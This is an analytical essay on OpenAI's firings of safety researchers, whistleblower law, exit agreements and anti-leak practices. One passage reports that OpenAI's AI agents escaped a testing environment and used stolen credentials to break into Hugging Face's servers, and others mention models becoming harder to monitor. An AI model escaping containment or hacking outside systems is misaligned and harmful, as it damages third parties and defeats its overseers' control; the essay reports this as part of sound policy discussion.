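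Bullock gave no reasons for the "probably shouldn't" in the remarks Nolan quoted, but there are some fairly good ones. A private researcher may not have the legal duties that a government agency has, or the procedure for handling secrets that it usually has, and anyone can claim to work on AI safety. If the law protected all sharing with such people, a company could do little about an employee who gave its plans to a friend at a rival, as long as the friend was interested in safety.

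Congressman Greg Casar saw the dismissals differently, writing that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers", and promised to demand transparency from OpenAI. LawAI's own analysis of SB 53 lists as a limitation that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. This is compatible with Bullock's view, since a public warning about an imminent danger differs from a private exchange of documents.

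The best argument for protecting some disclosures to outsiders is that the official recipients may be unable to help. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could report a real danger to state or federal officials and see nothing happen, while an outside specialist would at least understand the problem. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, are more hopeful about the state. They note that the attorney general's office is hiring an AI expert, and think good enforcement would push companies to improve their own reporting systems.

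A limited exception for emergencies seems reasonable. The European Union already protects people who go public if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if they have tried the official channels and got no adequate response. But Aschenbrenner would not have qualified for that protection either. He was asking three researchers for feedback on a brainstorm, and he had not raised an alarm or exhausted any channel. Protecting him would require the law to cover ordinary consultation between researchers, which would be a much larger change than extending whistleblower law.

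California restricts employers' control over their staff's political activities, in the same chapter of the Labor Code as section 1102.5. Aschenbrenner could try to argue that this protected his policy conversations with outsiders, which OpenAI also held against him. The claim would be unusual, because he was mostly predicting what the government would do and was not campaigning for anything, but it might be stronger than any claim about the document.

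### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, fits the security memo better than either California law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", defined as any security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. The definition explicitly covers acquisition by foreign entities.

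Aschenbrenner's memo matches the definition almost exactly where it dealt with model weights. The match is less certain for algorithmic secrets, because the bill refers to advanced AI systems and an idea for training one may not count. He would not have to identify a law that OpenAI had broken, because the bill also covers a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that federal law has used this standard for decades, but only for government employees.

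The bill would protect people who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, their supervisors, or anyone at the company they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to private outsiders, so sharing the preparedness document with them would still be unprotected.

An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force a claim into arbitration first. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes how whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI agreements that allegedly required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since fixed the agreements.

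The bill has made little progress. It was referred to a Senate committee in May 2025, and a year later the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. As of August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The 2025 text has no provision for earlier dismissals, so even if Congress passed it, it would probably come too late for Aschenbrenner.

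## How OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in 2026 compare

OpenAI again fired safety researchers over confidential information in 2026. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three researchers said they had followed the company's norms, and Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

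Their case differs from Aschenbrenner's, although both involve an accusation about information and very few details. Korbak says OpenAI fired him for talking to an outside group, but the company had given him the job of dealing with that group. Wang says it fired her over access to an email inbox, which has little to do with leaking in the usual sense.

### The hack and the outside investigators

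In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information for a task.

OpenAI gave two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days to examine its internal records of the hack. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Nolan wrote that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators more access in future.

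Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped run a programme on making the case that AI systems are safe. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

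All three worked on subjects that were awkward for OpenAI that summer. That gives some reason to suspect retaliation, but it also means they handled unusually sensitive information.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told the Journal that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling" such information. "Accessing" fits what Wang says she was told, and the rest fits Korbak and Balesni better.

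Early reports said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. Nolan noted that Bloomberg had reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The description is vague, but the information sounds more sensitive than the AGI date in Aschenbrenner's preparedness document. It is closer to the reference to a future computing cluster, which he says he removed before sharing the document.

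OpenAI gave a longer reply on 9 October, the morning after the researchers published a letter about their firing. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI also said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI praised the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" and denied that this was related to the firings.

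OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct, without linking the firings to METR or the hack. But if the misconduct went "beyond" the work with evaluators, that work was presumably part of it.

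All these statements describe the three as a group. "More than once" could mean that each of them broke the rules repeatedly, or that the three committed several violations between them. The statements don't specify what each person allegedly did, and the three people's own accounts suggest that OpenAI had a different complaint about each.

OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo by an unnamed research leader, which it said had gone to staff on Wednesday 7 October. The leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The researchers did not publish those recommendations until Thursday, so OpenAI's leadership must have seen them beforehand.

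The public version of the denial went further: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". Taken literally, "have not" also covers 2024, so this is OpenAI's broadest denial of retaliation against Aschenbrenner, although it does not mention him. Like the company's 2024 denial, it does not rule out that his HR warning decided the penalty.

### What the three researchers say

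Korbak says OpenAI called him to a meeting with its head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He wrote on X that the only reason he got was the way he had communicated with METR, with "No details on what I said or did or when" and nothing in writing. He responded that "Talking to METR was my job."

Balesni says OpenAI told him in an exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, but says he never shared any. He invited OpenAI to send the three its specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it would not.

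Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given access for recruiting, with permission, and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

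The letter, published on 8 October, was addressed to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. The researchers also defended Korbak's and Balesni's outside contacts. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them "as they then stood". According to the letter, Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to ensure their systems could still be monitored, which required a lot of talking to outsiders. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

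They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which had raised concerns that such models would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work. OpenAI does not accuse them of that leak in any of its quoted statements.

Something similar happened in 2024, when The Decoder guessed that Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had leaked Q*. If a company announces a breach without giving details, people will naturally connect it with the most recent leak to the press. The three researchers denied the connection within about a week, while Aschenbrenner did not explain his side in public for nearly two months.

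Despite the joint letter, the three researchers' accounts only partly confirm one another, because each knows best what happened in their own case and all three have an interest in how the public sees the firings. None of them responded to NPR's interview requests, and METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. METR must know at least what Korbak sent it, but its silence does not favour either side. It may be bound by confidentiality, and because it hopes to keep working inside OpenAI, it has a good reason to stay out of the dispute.

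### The cases side by side

The table gives each former employee's own account, because OpenAI has not publicly separated the cases.

| | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Korbak (2026) | Balesni (2026) | Wang (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason given | Sharing the preparedness document | How he communicated with METR | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | Accessing an executive's email |
| What was shared | A brainstorm, including a line on AGI planning | Not specified | Materials with sensitive details removed | No sharing mentioned |
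| With whom | Three unnamed outside researchers | METR | Outside groups, not named | Nobody mentioned |
| Part of the job? | Normal practice at OpenAI | Yes, as technical contact | Yes, with senior support | Access originally granted for recruiting |
| Earlier concerns | Security memo to the board, then an HR warning | No formal complaint in the letter | Pressed for limits on AI that is hard to monitor | Coined "pacing" |
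| Reasons in writing? | Not stated | No | Told on a call | Not stated |

Izmailov would have a column of blanks.

Korbak has the best defence on authorisation. Aschenbrenner chose his three readers himself and relied on what he said was the custom, whereas OpenAI chose METR and gave Korbak the job of dealing with it. But OpenAI had limited METR's access, so Korbak could still have broken a rule if he gave METR records outside the agreed scope or kept sending material after the six days. There is no public evidence that he did either, and OpenAI apparently did not tell him what he had done wrong.

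Balesni's case is closer to Aschenbrenner's. Both men shared written material with outsiders, and both say they first removed what was sensitive. The objection to Aschenbrenner was that an employee should not decide alone what is harmless. Balesni has a better answer to this, since he says he "checked in" with his managers and worked with senior people. But that might mean that a manager approved each document, or only that a manager knew roughly what he was doing. Executives can also support a project without agreeing to every disclosure it involves.

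Wang's case hardly fits the comparison. Her dispute with OpenAI is about how she came to open a message. Requests to the IT department and the email system's logs could probably settle it. If her account is complete, dismissal seems a very harsh response to an accident she reported at once. OpenAI's claim that there was more to it could refer to her, but the company has not said so.

In 2026, OpenAI and the researchers disagree most deeply about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI called its policies "clear" and its procedures "established". The researchers wrote that policies for the investigation were still being developed, and that conduct considered normal a month earlier might now get someone fired. Aschenbrenner made much the same complaint about sharing safety ideas with outsiders. Two sets of employees have now said this, more than two years apart, which makes it somewhat more likely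 that OpenAI's written rules are stricter than its daily practice. But people who have broken a rule may tend to say this anyway. The policies would help show which explanation is right, but neither side has published them.

The other main difference is what came before the firings. Aschenbrenner had received a formal warning for taking the security memo to the board, and he says OpenAI told him the memo was why he got "a firing and not a warning". The 2026 letter mentions no earlier warnings. Balesni describes his contact with board members as an accepted part of his work, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner reports from 2023.

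If OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni for a first offence, it does not always warn people before dismissing them over outside contacts. That is weak evidence against the idea that Aschenbrenner would have kept his job without the memo, because the alleged offences may be quite different and OpenAI had much more reason to be strict in 2026 than in 2024. It also gives no other explanation for the "firing and not a warning" remark, if someone made it.

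In the letter, the researchers said they had heard rumours about "a shared board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised this with them, and they thought it rested on a mistaken assumption. This memo is different from Aschenbrenner's security memo, although the mention of it sounds like a direct link between the two cases. The phrase could describe a document written for the board that somebody passed on, in which case the alleged offence would be a leak rather than a complaint to the directors.

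### What OpenAI disclosed

In 2024 the public learned of the accusation from an unnamed source cited by Woo and Palazzolo, not from OpenAI. In 2026 the company commented immediately, defended the firings on the record and referred to the three researchers by their first names.

OpenAI was therefore more open in 2026 about having accused someone, but it disclosed hardly any more about the accusation itself. ABC News noted that even the reply of 9 October was no more specific about why OpenAI had fired the researchers. The usual reasons for saying little still apply, but they are less convincing when a company has already told the public that three named people breached its trust. The researchers cannot rebut such a vague accusation, and some future employers will probably believe it.

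OpenAI also seems to have told the researchers less than it told Aschenbrenner. By his account, the company gave him four grounds, named the document and, when he asked, identified the line it considered confidential. A lawyer had interviewed him beforehand. Korbak says he got one reason and no details, and the joint letter does not mention any interviews before the firings. OpenAI's "thorough investigation" may still have included them.

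### Were the 2026 firings retaliation?

The researchers' argument that OpenAI retaliated against them is based mostly on timing and the subject of their work. OpenAI fired them within weeks of promising outside evaluators more access, and two of them had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

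On the other hand, OpenAI itself had brought in METR and assigned Korbak to help. According to the joint letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for a slowdown, so if the company wanted to punish dissent, it could have dismissed many other people. The three were also closer to outside organisations than most of their colleagues were, which would make them more likely to break a rule about outside disclosure even if nobody objected to their opinions.

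OpenAI's agreement with their recommendations is weak evidence, since a company can easily agree that it should be open. Its conduct towards outside evaluators is a better test. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. According to BNN Bloomberg, the company replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors and would give details within weeks. OpenAI could have kept that promise by signing a contract with another assessor, which would not have fully addressed the fear about METR.

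Congressman Greg Casar promised to demand transparency from OpenAI about the firings. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from OpenAI's models. Neither inquiry was specifically about the dismissals, though either could uncover relevant records. California law probably did not protect what the researchers allegedly shared with outside groups, so they would have trouble winning a whistleblower claim even if OpenAI's motives were bad.

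### The executive accused of discrimination

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to a summary by the radio station KFGO, that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who had opposed plans to allow AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, whereas the 2024 dismissals were over alleged leaks. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

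Like Aschenbrenner, she objected to something OpenAI was doing and later lost her job for a different stated reason, but her case does not help in judging how OpenAI enforces its confidentiality rules. Whether her dismissal was retaliation depends on whether the discrimination happened and how OpenAI treats other managers accused of it, and the brief public accounts do not establish either.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

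OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, the executive and the three researchers within about two and a half years. Izmailov had already moved off the safety team when his firing became public. These six dismissals show that the 2024 firings were not unique, but they don't show that OpenAI fires safety staff, or critics, more often than other employees.

The 394 petition signatures are the closest available denominator for estimating how often OpenAI dismissed employees who disagreed with it. Even if all three researchers signed, they would be under 1% of OpenAI's signatories. But signing a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues is a fairly safe way to disagree, so that percentage is weak evidence of the risk of going to the board alone. Interpreting it also requires a comparison with employees who did not sign, which nobody has published.

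For the leak cases, the more useful denominator is the number of employees who mishandled information in a similar way. If, for example, OpenAI fired 30 people for this in 2026 and three of them were safety researchers, that could be ordinary enforcement. If it fired only three people, all safety researchers, while dozens of engineers and salespeople did the same and kept their jobs, that would look like targeting. The press reports would be almost identical in both cases, because a salesperson fired for forwarding a document rarely makes the news.

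Some dismissals may also never have become public. Without the anonymous source in 2024, the public might never have heard about Izmailov's. According to Forlini, Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", but Wang does not name anyone in the quoted remarks. Wang may have meant the earlier firings that are already public, or people who left quietly.

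Departures are an even poorer guide than firings. Fortune (2024) listed five people in that year's exodus of safety staff, of whom only Aschenbrenner had reportedly been fired. Some of the others may have left because they felt unwelcome. A count of dismissals would miss those cases, which would matter to anyone studying how OpenAI treats its critics.

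## How rules against leaks fall on internal critics

A rule against leaks can fall mainly on a company's internal critics even if every leak it punishes is real. This takes five steps:

1. The company forbids staff to share almost anything they learn at work, because it can't list every secret in advance.
2. Staff share harmless things anyway, and managers tolerate it because the work would otherwise go more slowly.
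3. An employee complains about something, and managers start paying attention to that person.
4. Someone searches the employee's files and messages.
5. The search finds a genuine breach, of a kind that plenty of colleagues have also committed.

Aschenbrenner's account fits this sequence, but some steps are better supported than others. OpenAI very probably had a broad rule, since former employees have described such terms. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the looser custom and the search. He never said outright that his complaint caused the search, and if it didn't, he may just have been unlucky.

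Rules against leaks can fall on internal critics without anyone intending it. Managers may look harder at someone who has annoyed them and read any ambiguous line they find less generously. A complaint can also be a good reason for a search. A memo describing a company's security holes would be useful to a thief, so a security team might sensibly check who else has a copy.

### A hypothetical company

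In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 40% have broken the confidentiality rule in some technical way, and five are known critics. Nobody has published the real rate of such violations at OpenAI.

If the critics are as careful as everyone else, each has a 60% chance of a clean record, so a search of all five has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of finding at least one breach. On average, it finds two offenders. The company can dismiss those two and truthfully say that they broke the rule. The other 398 offenders keep their jobs because nobody searched their records.

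The company might dismiss everyone it catches, but the unfairness comes earlier, when it chooses whom to search. Someone who reviewed only the penalties would miss it.

| Share of staff who have broken the rule (hypothetical) | Chance of a breach if one critic is searched | Chance of at least one if five are searched |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 92% |

The last column assumes that the critics' records are independent. If all five work on one team and copy each other's habits, it is more likely that either all or none of them have broken the rule, and the 92% falls towards 40%. On the other hand, safety researchers may break such a rule more often than other staff because they consult outsiders more.

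Even when a company investigates only one person, as with Aschenbrenner, searching everything that person has written gives it many chances to find something objectionable. Suppose an employee has sent 100 documents and messages to outsiders, and a strict reader could object to 1% of such items. The chance of finding at least one objectionable item is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same figures apply if the company has a sound reason to search. Suppose a secret plan appears in a newspaper and only the five critics had access to it. Searching them makes sense, but the company still has a 92% chance of finding some breach, quite possibly one unrelated to the leak. A breach is therefore almost no evidence of why the company searched. Much better evidence would be what prompted the search, whether the company also searched non-critics with the same access, and whether it looked only for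 the leaked plan. In Aschenbrenner's case, only the last question has even a partial answer, because he says OpenAI went through everything.

The remaining staff can see colleagues sharing drafts without consequences, so they will also conclude from the dismissals that the danger lies in criticism. The 400 employees with a breach on their record have good reason to keep quiet. If the rule is vague, many of the other 600 won't be sure that they haven't broken it, and may keep quiet too.

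### Aschenbrenner's own case for strict rules

Aschenbrenner argued forcefully for strict secrecy at AI companies less than two months after news broke that OpenAI had fired him for leaking. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that thousands of people had access to the leading companies' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that staff talked too freely at San Francisco parties. He thought only dozens of people needed the details of any given breakthrough, and that companies could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them intensively.

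Aschenbrenner wanted even stricter measures to keep out a determined foreign government. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He also thought the US government would have to be involved, partly because it can threaten people with prison for leaking.

Aschenbrenner's best example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi had measurements suggesting that graphite would work for the atomic bomb project. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish them. Fermi thought this was absurd but gave in. German physicists had made a faulty measurement of graphite and had nothing to check it against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed their project.

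If he is right, the scientist who knew the result best misjudged whether it was safe to share. That is a strong argument against letting employees decide alone what is harmless, as Aschenbrenner roughly did with the preparedness document.

As with the security memo, Aschenbrenner could answer that he was writing about model weights and algorithmic secrets. He can consistently want a strict rule for those and object to a broad rule about everything, because a company that guards a few secrets closely can be more relaxed about other information.

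Aschenbrenner also considered the objection that security slows research. Even if tighter security made every American lab 10% slower, he argued, the country would be better off keeping 90% of its progress as a lead over China than having everything stolen and keeping no lead. A single company that tightened security would lose ground to less careful rivals, so he saw this as a problem for all of them to solve together. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign state, but expects that getting there would also slow safety research a lot. Aschenbrenner's comparison covers only the speed of algorithmic progress, not the harm of making it harder for safety staff to have outsiders check their work.

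Aschenbrenner would probably have been safer under clear rules, even strict ones. He took care to remove a reference to a future cluster, so he would probably have asked for approval if he had known he needed it. In the hypothetical company, clearer rules would protect critics even from a vindictive manager. If they cut the share of offenders from 40% to 5%, the chance of catching at least one of the five critics would fall from 92% to 23%.

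Strict rules alone could make internal critics easier to punish, since a rule too strict to follow makes nearly everyone an offender. A clear rule would have hurt Aschenbrenner if it had allowed only managers to take security problems to the board. Constant monitoring might have helped him, because it would have flagged the document when he sent it. He still remembered then who had received it, and somebody could have told him not to do it again.

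### The exit agreements

Aschenbrenner turned down his exit agreement about a month before the public learned how restrictive OpenAI's agreements were. On 17 May 2024, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported that the standard terms barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

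Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI that April, was among those who refused. In a statement that Zvi reproduced, he said OpenAI's paperwork and messages had made clear he would lose his vested equity within 60 days.

Altman apologised the day after Piper's report. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then obtained documents that made this harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary of them in *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and the strategy chief Jason Kwon had signed papers containing the threat, and some departing staff had just a week to decide. Not having read the papers closely would be a weak defence for terms this unusual.

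OpenAI dropped the terms on 23 May. It told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Although OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat to cancel equity, Gizmodo wrote that most employees had given in and signed.

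These agreements would have made selective enforcement hard to detect. The best evidence of it is how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. A former employee who had sent out similar drafts without punishment could hardly say so in defence of a fired colleague while banned for life from criticising the company. Some of the most useful witnesses may still be bound under the exception for mutual clauses, because people who leave after a dispute are more likely than others to negotiate a promise that neither side will criticise the other.

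Ending the agreements did little for current OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton credited the company for the change but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

The open letter that Achiam criticised, known as "Right to Warn", came out on 4 June 2024, the same day as Aschenbrenner's interview. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. The letter, which Zvi printed in full, asked AI companies for four commitments:

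1. not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
3. to let staff raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

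The third commitment would have covered Aschenbrenner's security memo to the board, if weak security counts as a risk from the company's technology. It fits the preparedness document less well. The line about AGI may not have been a trade secret, but he was asking for comments on his ideas, not raising a concern. The fourth commitment, which Achiam mainly objected to, would not have helped Aschenbrenner, because it covers people who go public with confidential information about risks, and he had sent the document privately to three researchers.

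Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that the whistleblowers' accusations were thin and suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The explanation is plausible, but people with nothing more to tell could also use it. Under broad secrecy rules, outsiders cannot tell a serious warning from a weak one, which hurts the critics and, if the warning is wrong, the company.

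In a letter of 1 July 2024, representatives of one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to act on a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements with employees. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. They also alleged that OpenAI made employees give up the payments that US law offers whistleblowers.

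In August, Senator Chuck Grassley followed up with a letter to Altman asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose something to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them (Grassley, 2024). None of this directly concerned sharing drafts with outside researchers, but if staff did need permission to talk to a regulator, almost any outside conversation about work could have been a breach.

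### What the Raising Concerns Policy changed

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting channel, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, the month the two dismissals became public. OpenAI (2026) gave that date when it published its revised policy on raising concerns. The line was probably of little use to Aschenbrenner, who had written his memo the previous year.

In the October 2024 version of the policy, OpenAI (2024) promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if it proved unfounded. Staff could go to their manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line, but the policy did not list the board. Complaints about business or policy decisions went back to the team responsible for the subject, so a complaint that the company spent too little on security would probably have gone to the people who had decided how much to spend.

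OpenAI improved on this in January 2026 with a policy that has a separate process for concerns about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team reviews these concerns and can pass them to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy also defines retaliation more broadly, to include "singling you out for negative treatment because you raised a concern", which comes close to describing a selective search. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew wrote that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other AI companies.

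If the 2026 policy had applied in 2023, HR would have had trouble defending a formal warning over the security memo, because the policy forbids adverse action meant to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. HR could still have pointed out that staff are supposed to take safety concerns to Compliance, which decides whether to tell the board.

The policy's follow-up check for retaliation would have missed this case. For certain kinds of complaint, OpenAI may contact the employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask about retaliation. The policy's examples are complaints about retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces. Under the policy, the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Even if someone had checked on Aschenbrenner, the check would have happened well before his dismissal, which probably came several months after he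 wrote to the board.

The 2026 policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and OpenAI said it still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An employee whose complaint is protected can therefore still be dismissed for having shared a document earlier. The policy does not specify whether investigators may search a complainant's files for other offences.

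AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that internal policies usually don't create rights that employees can enforce in court. It also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal laws. That figure doesn't by itself show that complaining internally is riskier than going to the authorities, because most people probably complain to their employer first.

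### Tighter secrecy since 2024

While OpenAI was writing these protections, it was also moving towards the security Aschenbrenner had asked for. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, summarising a Financial Times report, dates the first changes to the summer of 2024. Under a practice called "information tenting", only employees cleared for the o1 project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and kept its most sensitive technology on computers without an internet connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) added that the company vetted staff more thoroughly. OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI told the Financial Times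 that it was not responding to any specific breach.

Tenting has a mixed effect on critics. It makes clearer what is secret, so fewer people will give something away by accident. But one person familiar with the early version complained that "you either had everything or nothing", and employees with no access to a project can't raise an alarm about it. OpenAI has since refined the system.

OpenAI also appears to have made it much easier to search for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the text of a news story to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email. The tool suggests possible sources of the leak by finding where the information was stored and who had access to it. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool.

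A search that starts from a published leak is fairer than one that starts from a person, because it treats everyone with access alike. It would not have found Aschenbrenner's document, which never reached the press. But the same kind of tool could presumably take only a few minutes to read everything one critic has written. It could also search the whole staff, so that nobody would be unfairly singled out for a search. The hypothetical company would then have 400 known offenders. It could hardly dismiss them all, so managers would have to choose whom to punish.

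### Safeguards that might have helped

Treating the board as an authorised recipient would have made the most difference. Any employee could then have sent a director confidential information about a risk without being disciplined for it. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, HR would have had no grounds for its warning, and OpenAI could not have cited that warning as a reason to dismiss him instead of warning him again. He might still have lost his job over the document and his answers to the investigators, but the company would have had to justify the dismissal on those grounds alone.

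One drawback is that directors would get a lot of mail, some of it from people with a grudge or half the facts. A small office could sort it, as long as it reported to the directors and not to management. Managers would also worry about employees giving directors material to use in a boardroom fight, and after November 2023 OpenAI's managers had reason to. That is a real drawback, but a board can't supervise management if it hears only what management passes on.

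A clearance rule for outside sharing would require a named person to approve drafts before they left the company. A reviewer would probably have told Aschenbrenner to cut the line about AGI, leaving no leak to find. If the reviewer had approved the line, OpenAI could not easily have called it a leak later.

Reviewers would slow ordinary research and could quietly block anything embarrassing. A cautious reviewer would probably remove the remark that OpenAI had no timelines for preparedness, though outsiders might have had good reason to want it. A short deadline, after which the employee may send the draft, would limit the delays but do less to prevent censorship. Forgetting to ask for review would also become a new technical breach, so the company would have to make asking very easy.

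Clearance to share information matters more now that AI companies are inviting in outside evaluators. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, noted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI signed a White House accord on external evaluation two days before it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The three, who say they have worked inside an AI lab and help whistleblowers, concluded that a company under voluntary rules will share only what it wants to. A written record of what Korbak and Balesni were cleared to share would let someone check whether they broke the rules.

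Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to adopt. Before dismissing an employee, the company would state in a letter which rule the employee had broken, with which document, and how much any earlier warning had counted in the decision. Such a letter would have given either Aschenbrenner proof of the "firing and not a warning" remark or OpenAI proof that its reasons were different, and so settled much of the dispute over the security memo.

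Lawyers would draft dismissal letters carefully, and might have left out a remark as damaging as that one. Even so, a company that has put its reasons in writing can't easily change them later. The letter might have to quote confidential material, but the employee has already seen it. The main drawback for the company is legal risk, which the letter is largely meant to create.

**Comparator checks** test for selective enforcement. Before a dismissal, someone would find out how the company had treated others who did the same thing and whether it had searched anyone besides the accused. If sharing safety drafts was as normal as Aschenbrenner says, the check would have shown it. OpenAI could also have compared his case with Izmailov's, which outsiders can't do.

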